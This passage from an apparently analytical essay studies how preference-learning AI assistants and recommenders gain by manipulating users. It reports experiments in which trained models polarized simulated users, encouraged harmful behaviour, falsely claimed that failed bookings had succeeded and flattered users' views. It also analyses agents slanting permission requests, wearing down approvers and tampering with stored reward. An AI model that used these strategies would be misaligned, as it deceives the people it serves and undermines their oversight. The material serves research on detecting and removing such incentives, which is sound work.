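If preferences can't change, the last column disappears, the bottom two rows become identical, and the assistant does best by leaving everything alone, as the defence claims. The two rows differ once preferences can change. An assistant scored by the household's preferences at the time has no reason to corrupt the evidence, but it gains 2 by changing those preferences. Scoring by the original preferences removes this gain, though it can hold people to wishes they have good reason to abandon.

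If θ is fixed, the robot can discover what the human wants but cannot change it. This makes possible what Armstrong and colleagues call an uninfluenceable learning process, but the robot must also interpret its evidence correctly. A robot that knows it collected ratings on delivery day can allow for the timing. But a household assistant that takes every rating at face value and counts it towards its score gains from feedback tampering even if the household's tastes never change.

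The defence also assumes that every agent shares the user's reward. Ward considers agents that act for different people. One agent may gain by manipulating another agent's user so that the other agent learns the wrong reward. For example, a coffee company's agent could send a household repeated discounts until the household's assistant concludes from the purchases that the household loves the brand. The manipulation misleads the assistant even if its own objective is exactly right.

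Supporters of a fixed θ can reply that tastes in coffee may change while a deeper preference stays constant, such as a wish to enjoy breakfast without anyone engineering one's tastes. If θ represented that preference, a push towards capsules would count as a loss and the defence would hold again. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that such a θ can always exist in principle. Once someone has decided how to weigh a person's earlier and later selves, a fixed reward function over the whole history can express that decision. But someone still has to make the decision, and no known method can reliably recover it from behaviour.

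The paper illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up content and approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she gave her first instruction. Her choices, ratings and words show what she wanted at the time, and the assistant would need something more to know whether to serve her earlier or later preferences.

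How well the defence protects a household therefore depends on the task. A dislike of noise is unlikely to change during the afternoon it takes to choose a dishwasher, so an assistant can reasonably treat it as fixed. Treating tastes in food as fixed is much less reasonable for an assistant that picks the groceries every week for years, because what people eat shapes what they like.

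## What experiments show about agents that learn from users

A household assistant that picks the groceries could raise its score by flattering the household's preferences, for example by praising its taste in wine. It could also exploit preferences by learning who buys biscuits when tired and offering biscuits late at night, or change them, so that after a year of its suggestions the household wants different food. Only changing preferences is user tampering. Flattery and exploitation leave preferences as they were and work along the shorter path, from action through behaviour to utility. The early simulations measured changed preferences, while much of the evidence from real products is about flattery.

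### Recommenders with simulated users

In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns a reward of 1 for every click. Each of the five simulated users starts with a probability of clicking on articles from each source. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on. It uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

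With the two left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases. For about the first quarter of the episode, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's politics. For the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with the two right-wing users and showed the centrist user centrist articles. It followed the same patterns with users who were not included in its training.

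Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarizing effect into their simulated users. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, the program multiplied the user's probability of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averaged more than 1, capping the result at 0.75. The rule did not apply to centrists, so the recommender could not get more clicks by polarizing them. The researchers took the idea from studies of real social media users but simplified it heavily.

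The strategy could gain more clicks than it loses. Each right-wing article shown to the strong left user loses about 0.3 clicks on average, so seven or eight lose a little over two. If they raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.4 to 0.75, the last 15 articles gain about five clicks. The simulation shows that if recommendations polarize people, an ordinary learning algorithm can discover the effect and use it, but it is not evidence that recommendations do polarize people.

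The strategy earned little more reward than a cruder policy that chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their recommender learned to polarize users every time they retrained it, although a safer policy was available at almost the same reward. But the small difference in reward also suggests that a designer could have ruled out the polarizing policy in this setting and lost few clicks.

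A recommender can also improve its score by changing who its users are. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a news recommender that tries to predict which articles users will click on. Showing an article to one type of user always increased that type's interest in the topic. Users who liked what they saw came back more often, and others drifted away. The researchers stress that they built both effects into the simulation. They tested whether the training method made the effects larger.

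Some of the recommenders used ordinary training, which improves one prediction at a time. Others added population-based training, which runs 20 learners in parallel and replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest every ten steps. The second group became accurate sooner, and its users' interests and mix of users shifted faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training also caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. Typically, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

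The mix of users can change without anyone's preferences changing, because people who are hard to predict may leave. A company that sees its audience become more uniform therefore can't conclude that it has changed anyone's mind.

Population-based training selects learners by their results after several steps, so it favours those whose earlier choices made later users easier to predict, even though neither kind of recommender was supposed to plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues isolated this effect in a game with two actions, cooperating and defecting. Defecting earns half a point more now but reduces the reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that considers only its immediate reward should always defect. Agents with ordinary training almost always did, while those with population-based training often cooperated.

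Even Q-learning with a horizon of one step failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it learned to associate cooperating with the benefit of having cooperated a step earlier. This is another way for an agent's real horizon to exceed the one in its code. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's influence went to the learner that replaced it. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

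In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to predict, before a recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. Their simulated users' preferences could move around a circle. At two points on the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Users also drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The researchers acknowledge designing the simulation so that a recommender with a long horizon would act on its incentive to manipulate.

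They scored what each recommender showed by the preferences users had at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed:

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

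The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences so far that its items had negative value by their original preferences. The one-step recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalized recommender did well in the last two columns partly because its training rewarded the sum of all three scores. Its engagement was 30% lower than the unpenalized version's, and also lower than the one-step recommender's.

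A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the long-horizon recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's total over the three columns, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. A developer who approved releases by comparing such estimates with a fixed threshold could pass a recommender that should fail.

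### Language models trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same problem in conversation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then repeatedly trained the model towards replies with very good ratings and away from those with very bad ones. It learned different behaviours in four settings:

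- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, violence or theft. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for a booking, the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to claim success or to steer them away from booking.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
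- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

The political replies flatter preferences that users already have, and the therapy replies exploit them. The false booking confirmations are feedback tampering, because the user still wants the ticket and gives a good rating only because they don't know it wasn't booked. The advice setting comes closest to changing a preference. Users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, a setup that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. But even in this setting, the study measured a decision within a two-turn conversation, not what the person wanted afterwards.

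The short conversations also show that manipulation doesn't require a long horizon, since an agent that lies about a booking gets a good rating immediately. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves.

As in the recommender simulations, the researchers had chosen users who would reward bad behaviour, so they repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population in which most users gave better ratings to sound advice. The model could read background about each user, which described most as independent and the rest as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still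 did so when the background didn't say that these users were gullible.

This result depends much less on the simulated users being typical. It requires only that a few real people reward harmful replies and that the agent has some clue to who they are. An agent that infers preferences is built to pick up such clues. As a household assistant gets better at telling that one person cares about noise, it also gets better at telling that another gives five stars to anyone who agrees with them.

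The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which the filter was worse at recognizing.

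### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of its GPT-4o model that had been trained partly on ratings from real users. It began withdrawing that version three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The incident fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation five months earlier. But it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI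 did not report a test of the thumbs signal alone.

In OpenAI's checks before release, some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, automated tests looked good, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it largely because of those users' reactions. A user trial like this can't show whether a model has become more helpful or only better at pleasing people, because both raise approval.

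The incident is evidence of flattery and, where the model urged impulsive actions, perhaps of exploitation. OpenAI published nothing on whether users' preferences changed. It said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. As in the clickbait example, a longer horizon should discourage replies that users later regret, but it also increases the model's incentive to change what satisfies them.

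How strongly people reward flattery depends on who is rating and what. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people chose between answers from language models. People chose the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and often the user deserved agreement. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena votes probably resemble thumbs-up ratings more than the annotators' choices do.

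### What models do with a user's profile

Remembering details about users can make an assistant more likely to flatter them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 test messages from invented people, with and without a paragraph describing the person. Adding the description raised, by an average of 6.97 percentage points, the rate at which models endorsed something they should have questioned. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the message and the description. The researchers caution that tests with invented people don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

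Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 people. They asked several models for personal advice and checked whether the answers acknowledged any wrongdoing by the user. Adding a memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but not significantly for GPT 5.1. In a second test, models' explanations of politics leaned further towards a user's views only when the models could infer those views correctly.

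Both studies measured flattery and mirroring by the model, but not whether the user changed. Neither study trained the models to gain from knowing the user. The agreement appeared as soon as a profile was available, so it may come from habits learned in earlier training. Adding memory to an existing assistant can therefore make it more sycophantic even if nobody changes its reward.

### Whether real people's preferences change

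In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a summary of a survey about them. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. They also became more willing to say that people may seek friendship from chatbots or share intimate details with them.

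Personalization had no detectable effect on closeness or on how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions people accepted. It made people slightly less likely to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. People became less comfortable asking other people for advice after using the chatbot without personal information or the one with memory, but not after using the one that used the survey.

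A product scored on use would benefit from users' growing preference for a chatbot over a friend. But Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the change over the five days could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly or thinking about relationships every day. The chatbots also weren't learning from these outcomes. The study is therefore evidence that conversations may change what people want as a side effect, but not that a system learned to cause such changes.

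An experiment on the social network X provides stronger evidence that a deployed system changes opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative, but their party allegiance did not detectably change.

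In the recommender diagram, this experiment supports the arrow from posts to opinions, but not the one from opinions to engagement. People may have used X more because the algorithm chose posts they already liked, and the change in their opinions may not have increased engagement. Even if it did, the algorithm may have promoted conservative posts for another reason.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need an experiment that varies what the ranking algorithm optimizes, for example by having two feeds maximize the same measure of engagement over different time horizons. Researchers can already change feeds on a large scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 9,386 social media users kept their normal feeds or received one of five alternatives, four of them designed to reduce polarization. But those alternatives differed in the content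 they promoted, not in their time horizons.

Switching a social media feed's algorithm off has produced different results from switching it on. Bocconi University notes that a study of Facebook during the 2020 US election found that turning off its algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. On X, people who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no change comparable to that of people who moved the other way. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after it was off.

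*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared. An experiment that switches off a recommender for a few weeks can therefore show no effect even if the recommender has already changed its users. For the same reason, a household that stops using its assistant may keep buying the capsule coffee it learned to like.

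## How to compare the strength of the two incentives

Causal influence diagrams show that both versions of the household assistant can gain by influencing the household, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't show which incentive is stronger. To compare the incentives, an analyst needs to estimate how much higher each assistant could score by influencing the household than by leaving it alone.

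### What to measure

The definitions behind the diagrams compare averages, but the difference between those averages can be a misleading measure of an incentive's strength. In the earlier recommender example, calm users click on 20 of every 100 apolitical posts, and agitated users would click on 25. The difference is 5 clicks per 100, and value of control is also 5, because a recommender that could set moods directly would earn 25. But only political posts agitate users, and showing them loses more clicks than the agitation brings in, so the recommender's real gain from changing its users is 0.

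A better measure is the best score the agent can reach by any means, minus the best score it can reach while leaving the person as they would otherwise have been. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines both quantities but doesn't use the difference to rank incentives. For Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, the best three-step score is 100 with influence and 30 without, so the incentive has a strength of 70. Over two steps its strength is 0, because leaving Bob alone is the best policy. The difference is never negative, since an agent with nothing to gain from influence can refrain from it.

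To compare two designs, an analyst can take four steps:

1. Fix the task, the person and the horizon, such as one household's shopping over one year.
2. Express both scores in the same unit. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten makes its gain ten times larger but leaves its best policy the same.
3. Estimate the best score each agent can reach without manipulating the person. For the asking version, the baseline is an honest request that mentions the drawbacks, because even an honest request changes what the approver believes.
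4. Estimate the best score each agent can reach by any means, and subtract the baseline.

The result measures how much the agent could gain from manipulation, not how much harm it would do. For example, a household might lose far more from one bad purchase than from a year of slightly worse coffee.

### A worked case

Suppose a household places 100 routine orders and makes five large purchases a year. The asking version requests approval for each large purchase and fills the routine orders from a list the household wrote. The inferring version never asks for approval and chooses products from its estimate of the household's tastes. All the numbers here are invented.

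A grant is worth 8 more to the asking version than a refusal, and slanting a request raises the probability of a grant by 0.2 without penalty. Slanting five requests therefore gains the asking version 5 × 0.2 × 8 = 8, by the gain formula for slanted requests.

The inferring version can shift the household's tastes towards products that are easy to find and predict. It loses 20 points on unpopular suggestions while doing this, but then scores 0.5 points more on each of the 100 orders. Its net gain is 100 × 0.5 − 20 = 30 points.

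The inferring version therefore gains almost four times as much over a year, but the comparison depends on the number of orders. Over 40 orders or fewer, changing the household's tastes brings no net gain. At 56 orders the two incentives are equal, because 56 × 0.5 − 20 = 8. Beyond that, the inferring version has more to gain.

Now suppose the asking version also requests a standing grant to choose the products in routine orders itself. If the grant makes each of 100 orders worth 0.8 more to the assistant, the request has a stake of 80. Raising its probability by 0.2 is worth 16, twice as much as slanting all five purchase requests. The stake also grows with the number of orders the grant covers:

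| Routine orders | Asking: five purchase requests | Asking: five requests and a standing grant | Inferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 14.4 | 0 |
| 56 | 8 | 17.0 | 8 |
| 83 | 8 | 21.3 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 24 | 30 |
| 200 | 8 | 40 | 80 |

With the standing grant, the inferring version's incentive doesn't become stronger than the asking version's until 83 orders. Over a long enough horizon, the comparison depends on the gain per order, which is 0.5 for the inferring version and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the asking version. If the standing grant were worth 3 per order, the asking version would gain 0.6 per order and have the stronger incentive at every horizon.

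Tastes may also drift back. If the shift loses 2% of its remaining strength with each order, 100 orders bring in about 21.7 points instead of 50, and the gain falls from 30 to 1.7. Even with unlimited orders, the shift could bring in no more than 0.5/0.02 = 25 points, so the inferring version's gain would stay below 5, which is less than the asking version gets from its five purchase requests.

The permission-seeking agent therefore has the stronger incentive to manipulate when the person uses it only briefly, when a few decisions carry most of the stakes, or when one approval covers many valuable actions. An assistant that organises a house move is an example. The preference-inferring agent has the stronger incentive when it makes many small choices for the same person over a long time and the changes in the person's taste last, as with a daily news feed.

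### Refusal rates as ceilings

The 0.2 is the least certain number on the asking side. An analyst can at least set an upper limit on it, because slanting a request helps only when an honest request would have been refused.

In the worked case without a standing grant, with the 3% refusal rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, the gain from five requests would be at most 5 × 0.03 × 8 = 1.2, and the inferring version would overtake at 43 orders. With the 39% refusal rate for plans, the gain would be at most 5 × 0.39 × 8 = 15.6, and the inferring version would overtake at 72 orders.

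An agent can gain much more by slanting particular requests than the average refusal rate suggests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who approved every action individually refused about 60% of the requests that went beyond their goals. 12% refused to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but 79% refused to let it post publicly that they were travelling. An agent that overreaches therefore has much more to gain from slanting its requests than an agent that sticks to routine ones.

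An observed refusal rate gives too low a ceiling if the requests are already persuasive. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 Android users on their own phones for 30 days. The users denied 15.4% of permission requests that came without an explanation and 7.1% of those with one. An analyst who saw only the explained requests would set the ceiling at 7.1%, even though the explanations might already have prevented more than half of the refusals. In the worked case, raising the probability of a grant by the 8.3 percentage points between these two rates would be worth about 3.3 over five requests.

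Apps weren't randomly assigned to explain their requests, but the difference remained after Cao and colleagues controlled for factors such as country and attitudes to privacy. Some refusals may be missing from the data, because certain apps explain the request in their own window and never send the official one if the user declines. Explanations can help people decide, but an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps, which Cao and colleagues cite, found that many stated purposes were wrong.

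The ceiling can also be far above what an agent could gain. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same about full administrative control of a computer. Respondents who meant this would refuse such requests however the agent worded them.

Economists have worked out how much an agent could influence a decision by choosing which evidence to gather, without lying. In the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and will convict if the evidence makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and can choose which investigation to run but must report the full result.

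Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, even knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

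A household assistant that chose which product tests to consult, and reported everything it found, could similarly raise its approval rate from 30% to 60%. It would gain less with a stricter approver. If the judge needed to be 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get a conviction in at most 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, of cases, which is only 3 percentage points more than by revealing the truth. An approver who demands strong evidence can therefore refuse often and still be hard to manipulate.

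At the other extreme, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender of evidence gains nothing if the receiver would do what the sender wants anyway. An agent therefore has the most reason to slant its requests when approvers pay attention and its wording or choice of facts can sway them. In Anthropic's coding study, an agent would have had more reason to slant a dangerous request early in a session than after 50 prompts, when testers blocked hardly any such requests.

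A weak incentive to manipulate can thus be a sign that oversight has failed. A designer who compared permission systems only by how much an agent could gain from slanting its requests would prefer the one with the least attentive approvers. The comparison also needs to include how often approvers accept a bad request that the agent describes honestly.

The inferring version's gain from changing the household's tastes is also limited. If the household rates each order from 0 to 1 and the average is already 0.8, the change can add at most 0.2 per order. In the worked case, 100 orders would add at most 20 points, just enough to cover the loss from unpopular suggestions. Researchers have less evidence for estimating this gain, since even the experiment on X's feed didn't show how much a change in opinion adds to engagement.

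### Localized and diffuse pressure

Two incentives of the same size can act on a person in different ways. At 56 orders, both versions of the assistant in the worked case can gain 8 points. The asking version gains 1.6 points at each of five requests, so its pressure is localized, acting at identifiable moments. The inferring version gains an average of 0.14 points per order, so its pressure is diffuse, acting on every interaction.

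Pressure is easier to check for when it is confined to a few requests. A log of the five requests contains every message the asking version could have slanted, and a reviewer could check each one against the product's specifications. The inferring version's log contains 56 suggestions, and each may look sensible on its own, for example because capsule coffee was on offer that week. To find a pattern, the reviewer has to compare the whole series with what an assistant without the incentive would have suggested. The household's later purchases won't help much, because if the household has come to like capsules, the suggestions will look well chosen.

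People are also more likely to notice localized pressure, since they can at least see from a request that they have a decision to make. But they may not know how well they are deciding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, even the group that wrote rules in advance, which blocked the least overreach, reported feeling highly in control.

A log of requests is useful only if the requests describe what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them, including 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

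Diffuse pressure often reaches more people. Only the approver needs to read a request for a dishwasher, but a year of food suggestions affects everyone who eats in the household, including children who never rate anything. A recommender can put the same pressure on millions of users. Localized pressure can also reach many people, because a model that has learned to leave out drawbacks may do so in requests to a million approvers, though each request leaves a message that someone can check.

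The two kinds of pressure don't match the two designs perfectly. An inferring assistant that chooses when to ask for a rating is under localized pressure at that moment, as in the earlier example where it asks on the day the dishwasher arrives.

### Fanatics and yes-men

Alignment researchers have contrasted two kinds of person that an AI system might have an incentive to create. A fanatic has values that are easy for the system to satisfy, while a yes-man agrees to anything the system suggests.

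The details of a system's objective determine which strong preference it has reason to encourage in users. Suppose a preference-inferring assistant scores slightly higher with a household that loves capsule coffee than with one that loves fresh beans, so it has reason to push households toward capsules. If its developers rescale the scores so that satisfying a bean drinker adds more to the score, it has reason to push them toward beans instead.

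This suggests a test for steering. If the assistant only learns what the household likes, rescaling the scores in this way should barely change the household's eventual tastes. If the household ends up loving capsules under one scale and beans under the other, the assistant is probably choosing the tastes itself.

The test fails for users who accept every suggestion, because they are useful to the assistant under almost any objective. A household like this will take capsules under one scale and beans under the other, without strongly preferring either. An analyst looking for changes in its values could find the same compliant household each time and wrongly conclude that the assistant had no influence.

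A permission-seeking agent's score depends on getting approval, so it benefits from an approver who agrees to everything, even one who doesn't like what they approve. A preference-inferring agent can benefit from that kind of person or from someone whose tastes are easy to satisfy. If it learns from star ratings, the two are equally valuable to it when the first gives everything five stars.

A yes-man is also the more dangerous result in one respect, because a household that has stopped refusing requests is unprotected against every later one, including those from other agents. A household devoted to capsule coffee can still refuse a bad insurance policy.

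### Whether permission keeps the pressure localized

A permission-seeking agent that makes only a few unrelated requests is arguably safer than a preference-inferring one, because the pressure to manipulate acts only at those requests, where a designer can watch for it. This argument becomes less convincing as the number of requests grows, because the agent can then gain by changing the approver's general willingness to say yes.

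If the asking version makes 100 requests a year, each with a stake of 8, raising that willingness by one percentage point is worth 100 × 0.01 × 8 = 8, the same as slanting five requests by 20 percentage points each. The calculation has the same form as the one for a changed preference. In effect, the agent has an incentive to change one particular preference, the approver's attitude to its requests.

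Approvers do seem to have such a general attitude. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a request if experience or reputation had led them to trust the tool or its vendor. An agent can influence that trust between requests through its tone, its reports on finished work and its handling of mistakes. Much of this is good service, so the effect of the pressure is hard to distinguish from an honest effort to be useful.

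Each yes would affect more decisions if software answered some requests on the approver's behalf. Wu and colleagues built a model for this purpose, which predicts whether a person will let an agent share a piece of data. It was right 66.9% of the time without any record of the person's decisions, and a record of one to four earlier queries improved its accuracy by 10.8%. If a system like this learns from a yes that the agent won by slanting a request, it may approve later requests that the person never sees. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue.

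Repeated requests can also lead people to give standing permission. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who set rules before they saw any requests chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. By contrast, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users, who face prompts throughout their work, have either used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These are different people doing different tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that the prompts changed anyone's mind. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive users to always allow. In 80 of its 290 reports, the user had approved everything in advance.

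If frequent prompts make users more likely to grant standing permission, an agent can gain by asking more often than it needs to. Each request could be honest, so a reviewer who checked them individually would find nothing wrong. This strategy benefits the agent only if its score also covers later requests, and none of these studies shows that an agent has learned it.

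## How to remove the incentive to win approval

In the earlier dishwasher example, slanting a request raised the probability of a grant from 0.6 to 0.8. This gained the assistant 1.6 in expected value, because a grant was worth 8 more to it than a refusal. Designers can try to eliminate that gain by changing which ratings the agent learns from, how far ahead its rewards reach, what a refusal is worth, or who writes the request.

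### Decoupled approval

In Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval method, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, a, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, the query k. It learns only from the rating of k. An ordinary agent learns from the rating of the action it has just taken, so an action that corrupts the rating gets credit for the inflated score.

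Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's honest rating of k in situation s. The agent sees this rating plus a corruption c(s′), which depends on the situation s′ that action a brought about. The policy-gradient version of the method changes the policy's parameters θ by

α × [δ(s, k) + c(s′)] × ∇ log π(k | s),

where α is the learning rate, π(k | s) is the probability that the policy picks k, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which θ has to move to make k more likely. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average update (leaving out α) splits into two parts:

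E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is always zero because it is the gradient of the sum of all the action probabilities, which is 1 for every θ. The corruption therefore cancels on average, and only the honest ratings affect the policy.

Suppose an assistant can either buy what the household asked for, which deserves a rating of 1, or edit the file that stores its ratings, which deserves 0. Editing adds 5 to the next rating, and the assistant does each half the time. An ordinary agent receives a rating of 1 for buying and 5 for editing, so it learns to edit. With decoupling, half of all ratings get the extra 5 regardless of which action the query asks about. Buying then averages 3.5 and editing 2.5, so buying is still rated 1 point higher, as it should be.

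Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Most simulated environments deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot tamper with. In REALab, the distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object. In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

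| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

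The agent with the secure reward had nothing to gain from the blocks and still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the best decoupled agent did as well as could be expected. But most of the improvement came from replacing long-run reward with approval of one action at a time, before decoupling was added. Without decoupling, the approval-trained agents threw a block when they came across one on the way to the apples, but they did not go looking for blocks. Uesato and colleagues warn that this part of the result depends on the task, because in other tasks the best route may include a chance to tamper.

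The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term consequences of actions, including many that the agent never takes. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate one by one.

The proof requires the corruption to be the same for every query. Some influence on an approver roughly meets this condition. If an assistant's cheerful tone makes the approver rate everything two points higher, the two points cancel, and the assistant has no reason to cultivate the approver's general goodwill. Yes-or-no answers fit the condition less well, because a request that nearly always succeeds has little room to improve. Suppose a good request gets a yes 95% of the time and a bad one 40%, and months of flattery raise these figures to 99% and 80%. Training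 still favours the good request, but by 19 percentage points instead of 55.

A persuasive request breaks the assumption because its wording is part of the query. The corruption now depends on the query, so it becomes c(k), and the average of c(k) × ∇ log π(k | s) is generally not zero. Suppose an honest request earns a rating of 1, and a slanted one deserves 0 but reads so well that it earns 3. The assistant then learns to slant its requests, whichever action it carries out afterward.

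Uesato and colleagues discuss a milder failure, self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the ratings of queries about themselves. They suspect that decoupling can still work if these actions are rare. In the file-editing example, suppose editing adds 5 only to ratings of editing. The bonus then applies only when the assistant draws editing both as its action and as its query. If it edits with probability p, editing gets an average rating of 5p, which is below the 1 for buying as long as p is under 0.2. Rarity does not protect against a slanted request in this way, because the approver sees the slant every time the assistant submits the request as a query.

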